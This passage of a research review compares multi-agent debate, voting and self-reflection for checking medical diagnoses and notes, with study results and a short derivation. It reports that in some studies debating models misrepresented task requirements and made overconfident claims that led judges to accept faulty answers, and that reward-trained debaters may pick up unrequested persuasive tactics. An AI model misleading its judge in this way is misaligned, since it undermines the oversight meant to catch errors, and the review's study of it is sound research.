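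Even the full system's false-alarm rate of about 26% would be hard to tolerate on a ward. If 5% of notes contained a wrong term and the system caught every one, only about one flagged note in six would contain an error. Without the passages, the proportion would fall to about one in sixteen, and staff would soon stop reading the warnings.

### How far the results isolate the attack

Of these results, Dialectic-Med's threshold test comes closest to measuring the effect of the attack alone, and it favours an attacker whose objections must rest on visible evidence. MAI-DxO's advantage over GPT-5 reflects all five of its roles together, and its best score in 2025 also relied on repeated runs. Retrieval explains much of BLUEmed's restraint and may explain some of the accuracy that Maiga and colleagues report. The 2024 simulation started from the worst possible baseline, so its results could only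 improve or stay the same.

Unlike the other systems, the adversarial version in Almasoud's rare-disease study did far worse than a single model answering alone. Its critic had to object to every diagnosis and couldn't order a test that might prove the objection wrong. MAI-DxO's attacker can prompt a blood test, and Dialectic-Med's has to find evidence in the image. This difference in how attackers use evidence may matter more than whether a system has an attacker.

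## Debate compared with voting and self-review at equal cost

Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with a single run of its underlying model, so some of the panel's gain may come from the extra calls alone. The debate over the man with chest pain took six calls. A hospital could instead use six calls to get independent diagnoses and take a majority vote. It could also use them for independent reflection, in which, for example, two models each write a diagnosis and revise it twice without seeing the other's. The vote tests the effect of repetition, and independent reflection tests the effect of revision without an opponent. Debate is worth using only if it outperforms both.

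Comparing debate only with a single answer can make it look helpful even when it does worse than a simple vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave 272 professional-level medical questions to five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One copy answering alone averaged 74.4% accuracy. The group reached 80.2% after two rounds of cooperative debate, in which each copy saw some of the others' answers, but a vote among five answers without debate reached 82.0%. The debate also needed 15 model calls, compared with five for the vote.

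The method used to extract final answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On a set of school mathematics problems, Choi and colleagues told the models to state the final answer in a fixed format, and voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they extracted answers with the rules from an earlier debate paper, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. The older rules sometimes missed correct answers and counted them as wrong, so part of debate's reported advantage may come from how the answers were formatted.

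### Why talking may leave the average unchanged

Across seven tests, voting had the highest average score for both of the small models that Choi and colleagues studied in most detail. They explain this with a mathematical model of cooperative debate. In this model, each debater gives every possible answer a weight, and the chance that it states an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the debater adds one to an answer's weight for every debater, itself included, that chose that answer.

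Suppose a debater's weight for the right answer is α and its total weight is A, so that its belief in the right answer is p = α/A. If c of the n debaters were right in the last round, its new belief is

p_new = (α + c) / (A + n)

When all the debaters start with the same belief, the expected number of right answers is np. Since α = pA, the expected new belief is

E[p_new] = (pA + np) / (A + n) = p

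Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. It can rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value stays the same.

For example, five copies of a model might each give a weight of 6 to the right diagnosis and 4 to the wrong one. Each copy's belief in the right diagnosis is then 0.6, and on average three of the five state it. Each copy adds 1 to a diagnosis's weight for every copy that states it, so the new belief is (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is again 0.6. If all five state the right diagnosis, belief rises to 11/15, or 0.73. If only one does, it falls to 7/15, or 0.47. The average of all possible results, weighted by their probability, is exactly 0.6.

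A vote does better than this because independent mistakes partly cancel out. A majority of five independent answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, is right 68.3% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a vote taken after one round of debate is right slightly less often, 67.5% of the time, because the copies' answers now depend on the same first-round results. Five copies debating for two rounds would take 15 calls, and a vote among 15 independent answers, which takes the same number of calls, would be right 78.7% of the time.

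Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives most often, which is a weakness in a safety check. If each copy has a 40% chance of being right, a vote of five is right 31.7% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further. A model that usually mistakes a torn aorta for a heart attack will therefore make that mistake more consistently when polled repeatedly. An attacker that points to the blood pressure in the left arm is most useful in such a case.

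The equation cannot represent that attacker, because it assumes that debaters count answers and ignore reasons. Under this assumption, an argument that cites a 38 mmHg difference in blood pressure between the arms changes belief no more than a bare guess would. If real models respond more to good arguments than to bad ones, belief in the right answer can rise on average. New evidence, such as a scan result or a guideline passage, also breaks the assumption, because it changes the weights without anyone's vote. The equation also assumes that the final answers are counted. A judge can instead choose an answer that most debaters rejected, which helps only if the judge chooses well.

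Using different models is a less certain way to make debate shift the group's combined belief. The proof for a single debater requires that the debater's belief match the average belief of those whose answers it sees, which holds for identical copies that all see each other's answers. Choi and colleagues show that the group's combined belief can still stay level with different models, provided that every model sees all the others' answers and their total weights are equal.

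The data fit the equation fairly well on medicine. The average accuracy of five copies of Qwen2.5 7B on the medical questions stayed at about 80% over five rounds. But on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which the equation does not predict, so real debate can lower accuracy.

Choi and colleagues also measured how much debate would gain from preventing correct-to-wrong flips. They reran the debates with a rule that no copy could abandon a right answer, and Qwen's score on the medical questions rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. Practical versions that pull the copies towards the majority answer averaged 76.3% at best over the seven tests, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote.

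### Medical questions in M3MAD-Bench

Qwen's medical results include a small exception to the general pattern. Its best debate scored 81.6% and its vote 79.4%, a difference of six questions in 272. A larger comparison suggests that this was not entirely luck. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, ran several methods on the same questions with the same underlying models. In their main cooperative method, three models read each other's answers and revise their own over two rounds. Their adversarial method assigns one model the affirmative side and another the negative for three rounds. These are the scores on 500 MedQA questions:

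| Underlying model | One answer | Vote of five | Cooperative debate | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 49.4% |
| InternLM3 8B | 63.8% | 64.6% | 66.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.8% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.2% | 80.4% | 82.4% | 70.6% |

On MedQA, cooperative debate beat the vote with all five models, by an average of 2.3 points. On MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, the difference ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 2.8, with an average gain of 0.7. These margins are small, since two points on 500 questions is ten questions. The debates also made at least six calls, compared with five for the vote, and each call had more text to read. The margins are in line with an October 2026 study that found a gain of about one point over a vote. Still, the consistent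 advantage on MedQA suggests that the models sometimes respond to the reasons given for an answer as well as to how many agents chose it.

Adversarial debate scored between 4.6 and 15.6 points below the vote in all ten comparisons on the two medical sets. It also scored below a single answer every time, so the extra calls made the results worse. Li and colleagues suggest that misleading objections derail weak models more easily. The small loss with Qwen2.5 14B fits that explanation, but GPT-4o mini, the most accurate model on MedQA, still scored 9.8 points below the vote. The method requires the sides to disagree but does not require objections to cite findings in the record, so the result is stronger evidence against forced disagreement than against objections backed by evidence. Almasoud's rare-disease study is consistent with this interpretation.

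Results on the pathology images in the same benchmark show that an equal number of calls does not guarantee a fair baseline. With GPT-4o mini, cooperative debate scored 29.4%, compared with 18.0% for the vote and 39.6% for a single direct answer. The vote combined answers reasoned step by step, and on these images that style of prompt alone cut the score to 14.4%. A developer who reported only the comparison with the vote would be recommending a method that scored about ten points below a single call. The baseline needs the best available prompt as well as the same budget.

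Another cooperative method, in which each model reasons in a different way, did better on the images. It beat a direct answer by up to 8.2 points with three of the five models and lost by about one or two points with the other two. Li and colleagues think different approaches help more when there is an image to interpret as well as a question.

Li and colleagues also sorted by hand 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. In 65, the models had reinforced each other's mistaken assumptions. In 17, the right answer had come up but the final selection step did not pick it. In the other 18, either a model with the right answer gave way to a wrong majority, or the discussion deteriorated through repetition and formatting lapses. They do not say how many of these debates were medical.

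A better judge could have prevented the 17 failures and perhaps some of the 18. It would have had much less to work with in the 65, where a vote would probably have failed too. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often debate corrected a mistake that a vote would have left in place.

### Debate against independent reflection

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether models gain from each other's arguments or only from the chance to revise. Each team had ten copies of one model. Each copy answered once and revised twice, and a vote among the ten gave the team's answer. In the debate condition, each copy saw the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine before revising. In independent reflection, each copy received the same instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each copy saw reasoning about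 unrelated problems, to check whether a longer prompt alone made a difference. Every team made 30 calls per question.

The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on hard arithmetic and on hard questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting. Independent reflection beat debate in all six combinations of model and test. Five of the margins were between 1.7 and 6.0 points. The sixth was 27.6 points, for Ministral 3 8B on arithmetic, where debate scored 20.7%, reflection 48.3% and a single answer 24.7%. The differences for Llama 3.1 8B were small enough to be due to chance.

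Comparing debate with a single answer also overstates the benefit of debate for Qwen2.5 7B. On arithmetic, a single answer was right 25.6% of the time and debate 58.8%, but reflection reached 61.0% without any exchange between copies. Copies that read reasoning about unrelated problems reached 63.2%, so the relevance of peers' arguments had no measurable benefit. However, the unrelated reasoning was coherent and may have included useful arithmetic steps.

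Debate used more tokens than reflection even with the same number of calls, because each copy had to read what nine others had written. On arithmetic, Qwen used 18,240 tokens per problem in debate and 5,396 in reflection. Across the six combinations, debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. If the comparison had matched tokens instead of calls, reflection could have run more copies or more revisions.

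The experiment is a hard test of debate in some respects. Each debater saw at most 140 tokens of each colleague's reasoning, which would cut off a careful clinical argument. The copies had no assigned sides and no judge, the questions were not medical, and hospitals can now use far stronger models. The results therefore support a conclusion only about unstructured discussion among small identical models, for which asking a model to review its answer worked better and used less computation. Smit and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that debate did no better than advanced methods of prompting a single model.

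The same data suggest how much a good judge might add. In every combination, the share of questions that at least one of the ten copies answered correctly was 5.7 to 32.3 points higher than the share the team answered correctly. Part of that gap is luck, since ten guesses at a four-option question will usually include the right answer, so a judge would have to tell a well-founded minority answer from a lucky guess.

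### Medical systems against single models

Published medical comparisons look much more favourable to groups of models. Zhu, Li and colleagues (*The Application Landscape Analysis of Multi-agent Collaboration Research in the Medical Field*) pooled 30 comparisons from eight studies of multi-agent systems, in which several model roles work on one task. The pooled odds ratio was 2.22 in favour of the multi-agent systems (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 3.74). If a single model is right 70% of the time, a multi-agent system would be right about 84% of the time at that ratio, with a plausible range from 75% to 90%.

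Almost none of this evidence helps answer the equal-cost question, because the baseline is a single model rather than a vote. Ten of the 30 comparisons also come from two studies in which the roles work in one pass and never revise their answers in response to each other, so those ten don't test either kind of debate.

The arms of these studies also often differed in more than the number of roles. Zhu and colleagues assessed the quality of seven of the eight pooled studies. Only two of the seven used the same underlying model, token budget and tool access in both arms, and four did not report whether the token budgets matched.

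Altermatt and colleagues' test of GPT-4o on the Spanish-language medical licensing exam is one of the two well-matched studies. Leaving it out raised the pooled odds ratio from 2.22 to 2.40, a bigger change than leaving out any other comparison made. Its gain must therefore have been smaller than average, as one would expect if unequal conditions inflate the gains in the other studies. But one study is weak evidence of such inflation, and the other well-matched study did not clearly move the result in either direction. Zhu and colleagues removed one comparison at a time, and most studies contributed several, so the small changes they present as a sign of robustness do little to show how far the result depends on any one study.

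Gains vary widely among the diagnostic systems listed separately. A system for bowel obstruction raised accuracy from 87.2% to 94.4%. A panel of three simulated doctors and a supervisor, all played by GPT-4, raised the share of rare diseases it identified from 19.7% to 34.1%. DeepGut, a system for digestive disease, went from 52.9% to 97.8%. Much of DeepGut's 45-point gain may come from extra information, because its baseline was a tool that handled only one type of data.

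A more direct comparison comes from a system that Gui and colleagues built to screen patients for liver disease trials. The system can have three simulated experts vote on whether a patient meets a criterion, or have models with preset positions debate the question before an arbiter. Zhu and colleagues report a precision of 0.922 for the vote and 0.920 for the debate. Precision is the share of positive decisions that were correct, so these figures leave out eligible patients whom the system missed. Gui and colleagues meant the vote for straightforward criteria and the debate for ones that need more reasoning. If the debate did handle harder criteria, matching the vote's precision would count in its favor, but the results still give no sign of a large advantage.

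Broader benchmarks report smaller gains than the pooled figure. *MedAgentBoard* (2025) compares multi-agent systems with single models and with conventional methods on question answering, plain-language summaries, predictions from health records and the automation of clinical work. It finds benefits only in specific settings. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) describes the improvement over plain models as marginal, though its agents plan and carry out tasks rather than debate.

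The most recent test, *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), uses much stronger models. Eight models wrote second opinions on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each run, one model wrote opinions in several specialist roles, and a panel stage then reviewed and merged them into a final report. A language model calibrated against physicians' ratings scored reports on 190 cases. The panel's report scored higher than the main specialist's earlier opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, with the largest gains in setting priorities among the patient's problems, factual grounding and coherent reasoning.

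This is good evidence that a final report improves on the first opinion that goes into it, but weak evidence that discussion helps, because the final report draws on several opinions and rounds of review while the first opinion comes from a single role. The same model revising its opinion alone, with the same number of calls, might have improved just as much. Bokov and colleagues warn that multi-agent systems usually change the number of generations, the prompts and sometimes the reference material at once. The choice of model also affected quality more than the choice between a structured and a free-form report, which suggests that a hospital should consider a better model before adding procedure to a weaker one.

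### Different models, harder cases and outside evidence

Debate between different models rarely does better than debate between copies of the best model, but it protects a hospital that does not know which model is best. Supporters of debate can argue that copies of one model make the same mistakes and that different models would have more to teach each other. Li and colleagues tested this with teams of three different models. On a set of text questions that was partly medical, mixed teams in cooperative debate averaged 72.9%, matching the best team of identical models and well above the worst, at 63.6%. In adversarial debate, the mixed teams scored 62.4% and the best identical team 66.2%. Mixed teams did better in adversarial debate on image tests, by 49.6% to 46.0%, but none of those tests was medical.

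A team of different models can also vote, so it is fairer to compare its debate with its own vote. Zhu and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Akinseloyin and colleagues in which four models screened abstracts for medical reviews. Combining the models' independent scores worked best. Debate helped the weakest model considerably, but it also made the models' opinions more alike, which left less variety for a vote to combine.

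Khan and colleagues' 2024 study of cancer trial reports, also summarised by Zhu and colleagues, is more encouraging for debate. Two different models extracted data from the reports, and where they disagreed, each criticised the other's answer. This resolved 51% of the disagreements, and the agreed answers were right 76% of the time, compared with about 40% to 50% for the same items before the exchange. Voting cannot settle a disagreement between two models, so the exchange helped, though a second independent look might have produced some of the same gain. When the models had agreed from the start, they were right 94% of the time. A system that uses agreement to decide which answers a clinician can skip checking should therefore record whether the models agreed before or after the exchange.

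Another reply is that debate helps more on harder cases, since easy questions leave little to correct. *AI Agents in Clinical Medicine*, a 2025 systematic review, supports this. It found that multi-agent systems showed their clearest benefits on highly complex tasks. The rare-disease panel's 14-point gain also supports it. However, both results use a single model as the baseline.

Harder questions do not reliably favour debate over voting. In M3MAD-Bench, cooperative debate scored 0.7 to 5.2 points below the vote with all five models on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a general knowledge test, it beat the vote with four of the models and tied with the fifth. Bertalanič and Fortuna chose both of their tests for difficulty, and debate lost on both. Difficulty may matter less than whether a wrong answer has a flaw that a reader can point to. The impossible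 timeline in the enalapril case is such a flaw, but a missing fact about a rare disease gives the debaters nothing to find.

The best reply to Choi and colleagues is that debaters can use outside evidence, which their argument assumes is unavailable. If the attacker can search a guideline or order a test, the group learns something that none of its members knew, and belief in the right answer can rise for a good reason. The gains from evidence are large. In the systematic review, studies that gave a single agent tools reported a median improvement of 53 points.

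But those single agents benefited without an opponent. Yu Liu and colleagues gave a critic, a refiner and an arbiter access to a structured database on Alzheimer's disease, and average accuracy on related questions rose from 61.9% for plain GPT-3.5 to 74.8%. The plain model had no database, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the exchange or the references. BLUEmed also depended heavily on its reference passages.

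A fair test would compare the debate with a lone reviewer that has the same record, search tools and number of calls, but no instruction to oppose the draft. An attacker would be worth including if it prompted a search that the reviewer did not make, such as looking up what unequal blood pressure in the two arms means, without raising more false alarms on ordinary heart attacks, but none of the comparisons here measures this.

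## What follows from telling a model which side to take

Telling an attacker to object even to correct drafts limits what a judge can learn from an objection. Suppose an attacker objects to 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of correct ones. An objection is then eight times as likely when the draft is wrong, so the judge should multiply the odds of an error by eight. If the attacker objects to every draft, an objection leaves those odds unchanged. The judge can then learn only from the content of the objection, such as a blood pressure reading that the draft ignored.

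The defender has the opposite bias. A model told to defend a diagnosis of heart attack will try to explain the tearing pain as a symptom of one, and has no reason to mention a warning sign that the attacker missed. Neither model has an incentive to admit that the other is right.

In the prompts that Lv and colleagues published, an "angel" must argue for keeping each doubtful diagnosis and a "devil" must argue for dropping it. For every diagnosis, the devil must point out the angel's over-reaction and repeat that the finding lacks significance. The prompt gives it no way to accept a good argument. If the devil wins when it should not, the list omits a real diagnosis.

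Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analyse these incentives as a game. Each debater's payoff is the probability that the judge adopts its assigned answer. If Λ₀ is the judge's log odds for one of the two answers before the debate, the log odds afterwards are

Λ = Λ₀ + l_A + l_B

Each l is the logarithm of a ratio like the eight above, which measures how much more likely that debater's message is if the answer is true than if it is false. Because the payoff depends only on the verdict, each debater can settle into sending the same message whichever answer is true. Both ratios are then one, both logarithms are zero, and the judge's belief does not change. Chen and colleagues prove that competition alone therefore does not guarantee any improvement, even with a judge that reasons perfectly. This is a worst case, and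 they acknowledge experiments in which competitive debate was informative. But a real judge reasons imperfectly, so misleading arguments can also leave it worse off than if it had heard no debate.

### Roles set by a prompt and roles trained by reward

The debate game relies on debaters gaining something by winning, but a model that gets its side from a prompt gains nothing. It argues for that side because its earlier training taught it to follow instructions, and losing doesn't change the model. A developer can change its behaviour by editing a sentence in the prompt.

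Training by reward changes the model itself. The developer runs many debates and adjusts the model to make the kinds of argument that won more likely. The model may then acquire persuasive tactics that nobody requested, and editing the prompt may not remove them. By contrast, Lv and colleagues' devil and the debaters in Chen and colleagues' experiments are prompted roles. For such models, "incentive" is shorthand for what the model is and isn't instructed to do.

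### What an opponent can draw out

The best argument for assigning sides is that a judge cannot weigh a diagnosis no model has mentioned. A model that has settled on its first idea tends to write more in support of it, and instructing it to disagree makes it write something else. In the 2024 simulation by Ke and colleagues, where every initial diagnosis was wrong, a team with a devil's advocate often reached the right one.

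*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) later used a devil's advocate based on that design as a comparison method on 2,000 hospital records. Each record came with a list of true and false diagnoses for the patient, and the model had to accept or reject each one. A single model was already right about most of them. Methods were scored by macro F1, which falls when a method misses true diagnoses or accepts false ones.

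The benefit of the devil's advocate depends heavily on the underlying model. With Gemma 3 27B, the devil's advocate raised the score from 81.1 to 85.6, the highest of the eight methods. With Llama 3.1 70B, it raised the score from 78.7 to 83.1, but a majority vote reached 85.8 with about a third of the tokens. With GPT-OSS-20B, it scored 75.6, about the same as a single answer, and the share of records with every diagnosis right fell from 60% to 47%.

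Results were worse when the models had to write a summary of the hospital stay. A language model ranked the summaries, and with Llama the devil's advocate came last for reasoning, readability and usefulness. Objections help reject a false diagnosis from a list, but they help little with putting the correct findings together, which a summary also requires.

### The devil's advocate on medical exam questions

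The best-known design with a built-in devil's advocate did poorly in an early comparison. An angel answers the question, a devil disagrees, and a judge chooses the final answer and can end the debate early. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) tested this design with GPT-3.5 on three sets of medical questions and four other sets. The design's best configuration scored 58% on MedQA, compared with 60% for a single model and 65% for Medprompt, which combines several answers without debate. Across all seven sets, the final answer was on average less accurate than the angel's first answer. Smit and colleagues attribute this to the devil, which contradicted correct answers as readily as wrong ones.

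They then added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to agree with each other a given percentage of the time. On 376 questions from the US licensing exam, more agreement improved the angel-and-devil method by about 15% and a cooperative method by about 5%. With agreement set at 90%, the angel-and-devil method went from worst to best on the full MedQA set. That result is somewhat inflated, because the 376 questions used to choose the setting were part of MedQA. The 90% setting also worked with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model.

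More agreement did not always help. Strong disagreement worked better on 50 arithmetic problems that each had a tempting wrong answer, so the best amount of opposition seems to depend on how often the first answer is right. For a hospital checking mostly correct drafts, this favours an attacker that usually agrees. But setting a percentage is a crude control, because an attacker told to agree with nine drafts in ten still has to work out which one to oppose.

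Later tests with opposed sides support the poor default result. The adversarial method in M3MAD-Bench scored below a single answer in all ten medical comparisons. Chen and colleagues retested the angel-and-devil method on a task closer to verification, finding errors in non-medical answers written by GPT-4. They used the F2 score, which weights missed errors more heavily than false alarms. With six pairings of newer models, the method scored 13 to 50 points below the better of the two models working alone. These tests do not show whether the agreement instruction would still help current models.

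Chen and colleagues also tested a competitive debate without the angel and devil personas, and it often missed errors that a single model caught. With GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 as debaters, it scored 24.9, while GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.2. In the transcripts, debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims for their side. When a debater uses these tactics to defend a faulty answer, the judge may let the error through. Debate can therefore miss real errors as well as raise false alarms, and in medicine a persuasive defence of a wrong dose could do more harm than a false alarm.

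### Both sides grow surer of winning

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that debating models mostly do not recognise when they are losing, so a designer cannot rely on them to concede at that point. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after every speech each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

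The debaters' average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75% or higher, although their chances cannot add up to more than 100%. When models debated copies of themselves, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

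Confidence rose much less, from 67.0% to 70.1%, when Prasad and Nguyen told each model to consider why its opponent might win as well as why it might win itself. This is an easy precaution because it adds only one sentence to the prompt.

Medical debaters might adjust their confidence more sensibly, because a scan or laboratory value can settle a medical dispute, while policy motions have no correct answer. The models that debated policy were also much weaker than current ones. Still, a judge should give little weight to a defender's statement that it is 90% sure, particularly late in a debate.

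### Invented objections

The most direct medical evidence that debate makes models find faults in correct material comes from He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MedFact*. They asked models to classify 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them correct and half containing a single error. The debate method they tested came from the same angel-and-devil design, although they describe it as seeking consensus. Their precision and recall figures imply these rates for XiaoYi, a medical model, and DeepSeek-R1:

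| Method | XiaoYi: wrong texts flagged | XiaoYi: correct texts flagged | DeepSeek-R1: wrong texts flagged | DeepSeek-R1: correct texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76% | 38% | 91% | 75% |
| Debate | 82% | 53% | 96% | 84% |
| MDAgents | 85% | 56% | 98% | 83% |
| Model with three reference passages | 78% | 31% | 87% | 49% |

Debate led XiaoYi to flag six more of every 100 wrong texts and 15 more of every 100 correct ones. With DeepSeek-R1, the increases were about five and ten. All five models that He and colleagues tested with debate showed the same shift, which the researchers call over-criticism. The false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary text, because the researchers removed the texts that all seven screening models classified correctly.

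He et al. suggest that an agent visibly contributes to the discussion by claiming to find a new error, but adds nothing distinctive by endorsing a correct text. This hypothesis would explain why MDAgents, which brings in more agents for harder texts, had the same effect. Making a single model reason for longer also led to more invented errors. Assigning a model the opposing side is therefore only one cause of over-criticism, and asking for more scrutiny may be another.

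Reference passages had the opposite effect, reducing DeepSeek-R1's false alarms from 75% to 49%, though it missed a few more errors. XiaoYi improved on both measures. But the passages came from the same collection as the test texts, and general medical sources helped less. A hospital would need references that closely match the claims it wants to check.

Models also invent supporting claims when nobody assigns them a side. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) compared a single model with three kinds of group, one of which used cooperative debate. They checked the reasoning behind each answer for false, unsupported and contradictory claims. Of 36 comparisons with the single model, eight showed a clear increase in such claims and four showed a clear decrease. All four decreases came from one model, GPT-5.4-mini.

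The groups scored better on the task itself in 23 of the 36 comparisons. But a group can give a better final answer without giving sounder reasons for it, which matters if a clinician will read the debate transcript. Dropping the assigned sides would not solve this problem. The choice of underlying model had more influence than how the group was arranged.

### Sincere and role-played dissent in people

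*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment on a similar problem in human groups by Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments they believed came from three other people, though the researchers had written them all in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant on a low award. In the dissent conditions, the third argued for a high award and was presented either as sincere or as playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

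The role-played dissent mainly led people to think of more support for their original view, while sincere dissent was better at prompting them to consider other possibilities. In a second experiment, described in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) varied what people knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion, which could match the assigned position, contradict it or remain unknown. They measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and the sincere dissenter outperformed all three versions of the devil's advocate. An experiment with 201 employees and managers likewise found that groups with real disagreement searched for information less one-sidedly than groups with a devil's advocate.

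People have good reason to discount an opponent who was told to disagree, because the disagreement isn't evidence, as sincere dissent would be, that someone considered the case and reached another conclusion. The same reasoning applies to a judge model that has been told the attacker was assigned its side. The closest equivalent to a sincere dissenter would be a model that had produced a different diagnosis before anyone assigned it a side.

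Results from medical questions show a similar contrast, although the mechanism may differ. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took questions that one model had answered the same way eight times and challenged the model to reconsider. A devil's-advocate instruction alone overturned none of these answers. When the system also retrieved medical texts that might contradict the answer, the model abandoned 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones.

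Presenting evidence therefore worked where assigning a role did not, and it changed wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones. But of 746 unanimous answers on MedQA, 646 were right and only 100 were wrong, so at these rates about 27 right answers would be abandoned along with 14 wrong ones. An answer that changes under challenge is thus a better reason to consult a clinician than to accept the new answer automatically.

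### Letting the attacker agree

The simplest remedy is to let the attacker choose whether to object. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic chose to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge saw only the first model's defense of its answer.

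The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. When the critics were mistaken, they had usually endorsed a wrong answer and rarely invented a fault. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so further rounds of argument took more computation but barely improved the verdict.

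This is nearly the opposite of the over-criticism in MedFact, though the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole change to the freedom to agree. A critic can often demonstrate a programming error with a single input that makes the code fail, but can rarely show that a diagnosis is wrong so directly. In a medical check, an attacker that is allowed to agree will also sometimes approve a dangerous draft, so its missed errors need to be measured as carefully as its false alarms.

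Chen and colleagues kept two debaters with different views but told them to accept each other's correct points and supply missing evidence. The debaters also had to quote their sources, with an automatic check that each quotation was exact, and list ways their own claims might fail. Over ten runs with four pairings, this collaborative version scored 12 to 37 points above competitive debate. When the two debaters were about equally capable, it also beat the better debater working alone by 2.1 and 2.6 points. It still outscored repeated answers from one model using a similar number of tokens. When one debater was much weaker, the advantage over a single model shrank, and in one pairing it disappeared.

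The improvement over competitive debate is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from several changes made together. The quotation check could account for some of it, and a medical system could adopt that check even if its models still argued opposing sides.

### Scoring the attacker and swapping sides

Another remedy is to reward the attacker for being accurate rather than for winning. For example, it could state a probability q that the draft is wrong and receive a penalty of (q − y)², where y is 1 if the draft turns out to be wrong and 0 if it is right. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

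p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q equals p. For a draft with a 10% chance of being wrong, an attacker that claims certainty has an expected penalty of 0.90, and one that reports 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09. Constant objection stops paying.

Elasky and colleagues score performance on right and wrong answers separately and average the two. If they simply counted correct verdicts, an attacker that approved everything would score well whenever most drafts were right.

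Scoring also requires knowing the right answer, and a hospital may learn the right diagnosis weeks later or never. To apply the reward, someone has to use the scores to train the attacker, to choose between attackers, or to tell the judge how reliable each one has been, as Maiga and colleagues do in their system for medical notes. Announcing the scoring rule in the prompt is not enough. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which supports at least a test before deployment.

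Debaters who swap sides still have to argue the side they are given, but swapping can reveal a verdict that depends on who argued which side. Prasad and Nguyen tried to balance their motions, yet the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time before a panel of AI judges. Chen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini trade places. This also changed the judge, because the first debater's model always judged. Competitive debate averaged 71.0 in one arrangement and 62.1 in the other, while the collaborative version stayed between 83 and 84.

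A hospital could therefore run a debate twice, swapping the models' roles the second time, and send the case to a clinician if the verdicts differ. This doubles the computation and doesn't help when one model plays both roles. With only one model, the system could instead treat the rival diagnosis as the draft and attack that too. In the chest-pain case, it would then scrutinize the diagnosis of aortic dissection as closely as the diagnosis of heart attack it would replace.

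### Abstention in the CAMP panel

A model that must vote for or against a diagnosis has to guess when the question lies outside its assigned expertise. Lu and colleagues' CAMP (Case-Adaptive Multi-agent Panel) lets the model abstain. One model, acting as the attending physician, reads the record, accepts or rejects each possible diagnosis, and then chooses three specialist roles to suit the patient. Each specialist votes to keep the diagnosis, refuse it or stay neutral, and gives a confidence score, a quotation from the record and a reason. An addiction specialist, for instance, can stay neutral on whether the patient has a narrowed neck artery.

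These examples show how the votes decide what happens next:

| Keep | Refuse | Neutral | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Accept the diagnosis |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Reject the diagnosis |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Use the attending model's first judgement |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | Use the attending model's first judgement |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | The attending model weighs the arguments |

The last route can let a correct minority view prevail. In one case, two specialists rejected a diagnosis of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no signs of wider illness and the scans showed no abscess or mass. The third pointed to redness and swelling in one area. The attending model correctly accepted the diagnosis, reasoning that the missing signs would appear only in more advanced disease.

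CAMP scored 87.5 with Llama and 82.2 with GPT-OSS-20B, the highest of the eight methods with both models. With Gemma, it scored 85.1, slightly below the devil's advocate. With the much stronger GPT-5.4, it scored only slightly higher than a single answer, 91.31 compared with 89.95. These comparisons change the choice of specialists, the voting and the handling of disagreements together, so they do not show how much the neutral vote contributes. A fairer test would run the same panel with and without that vote.

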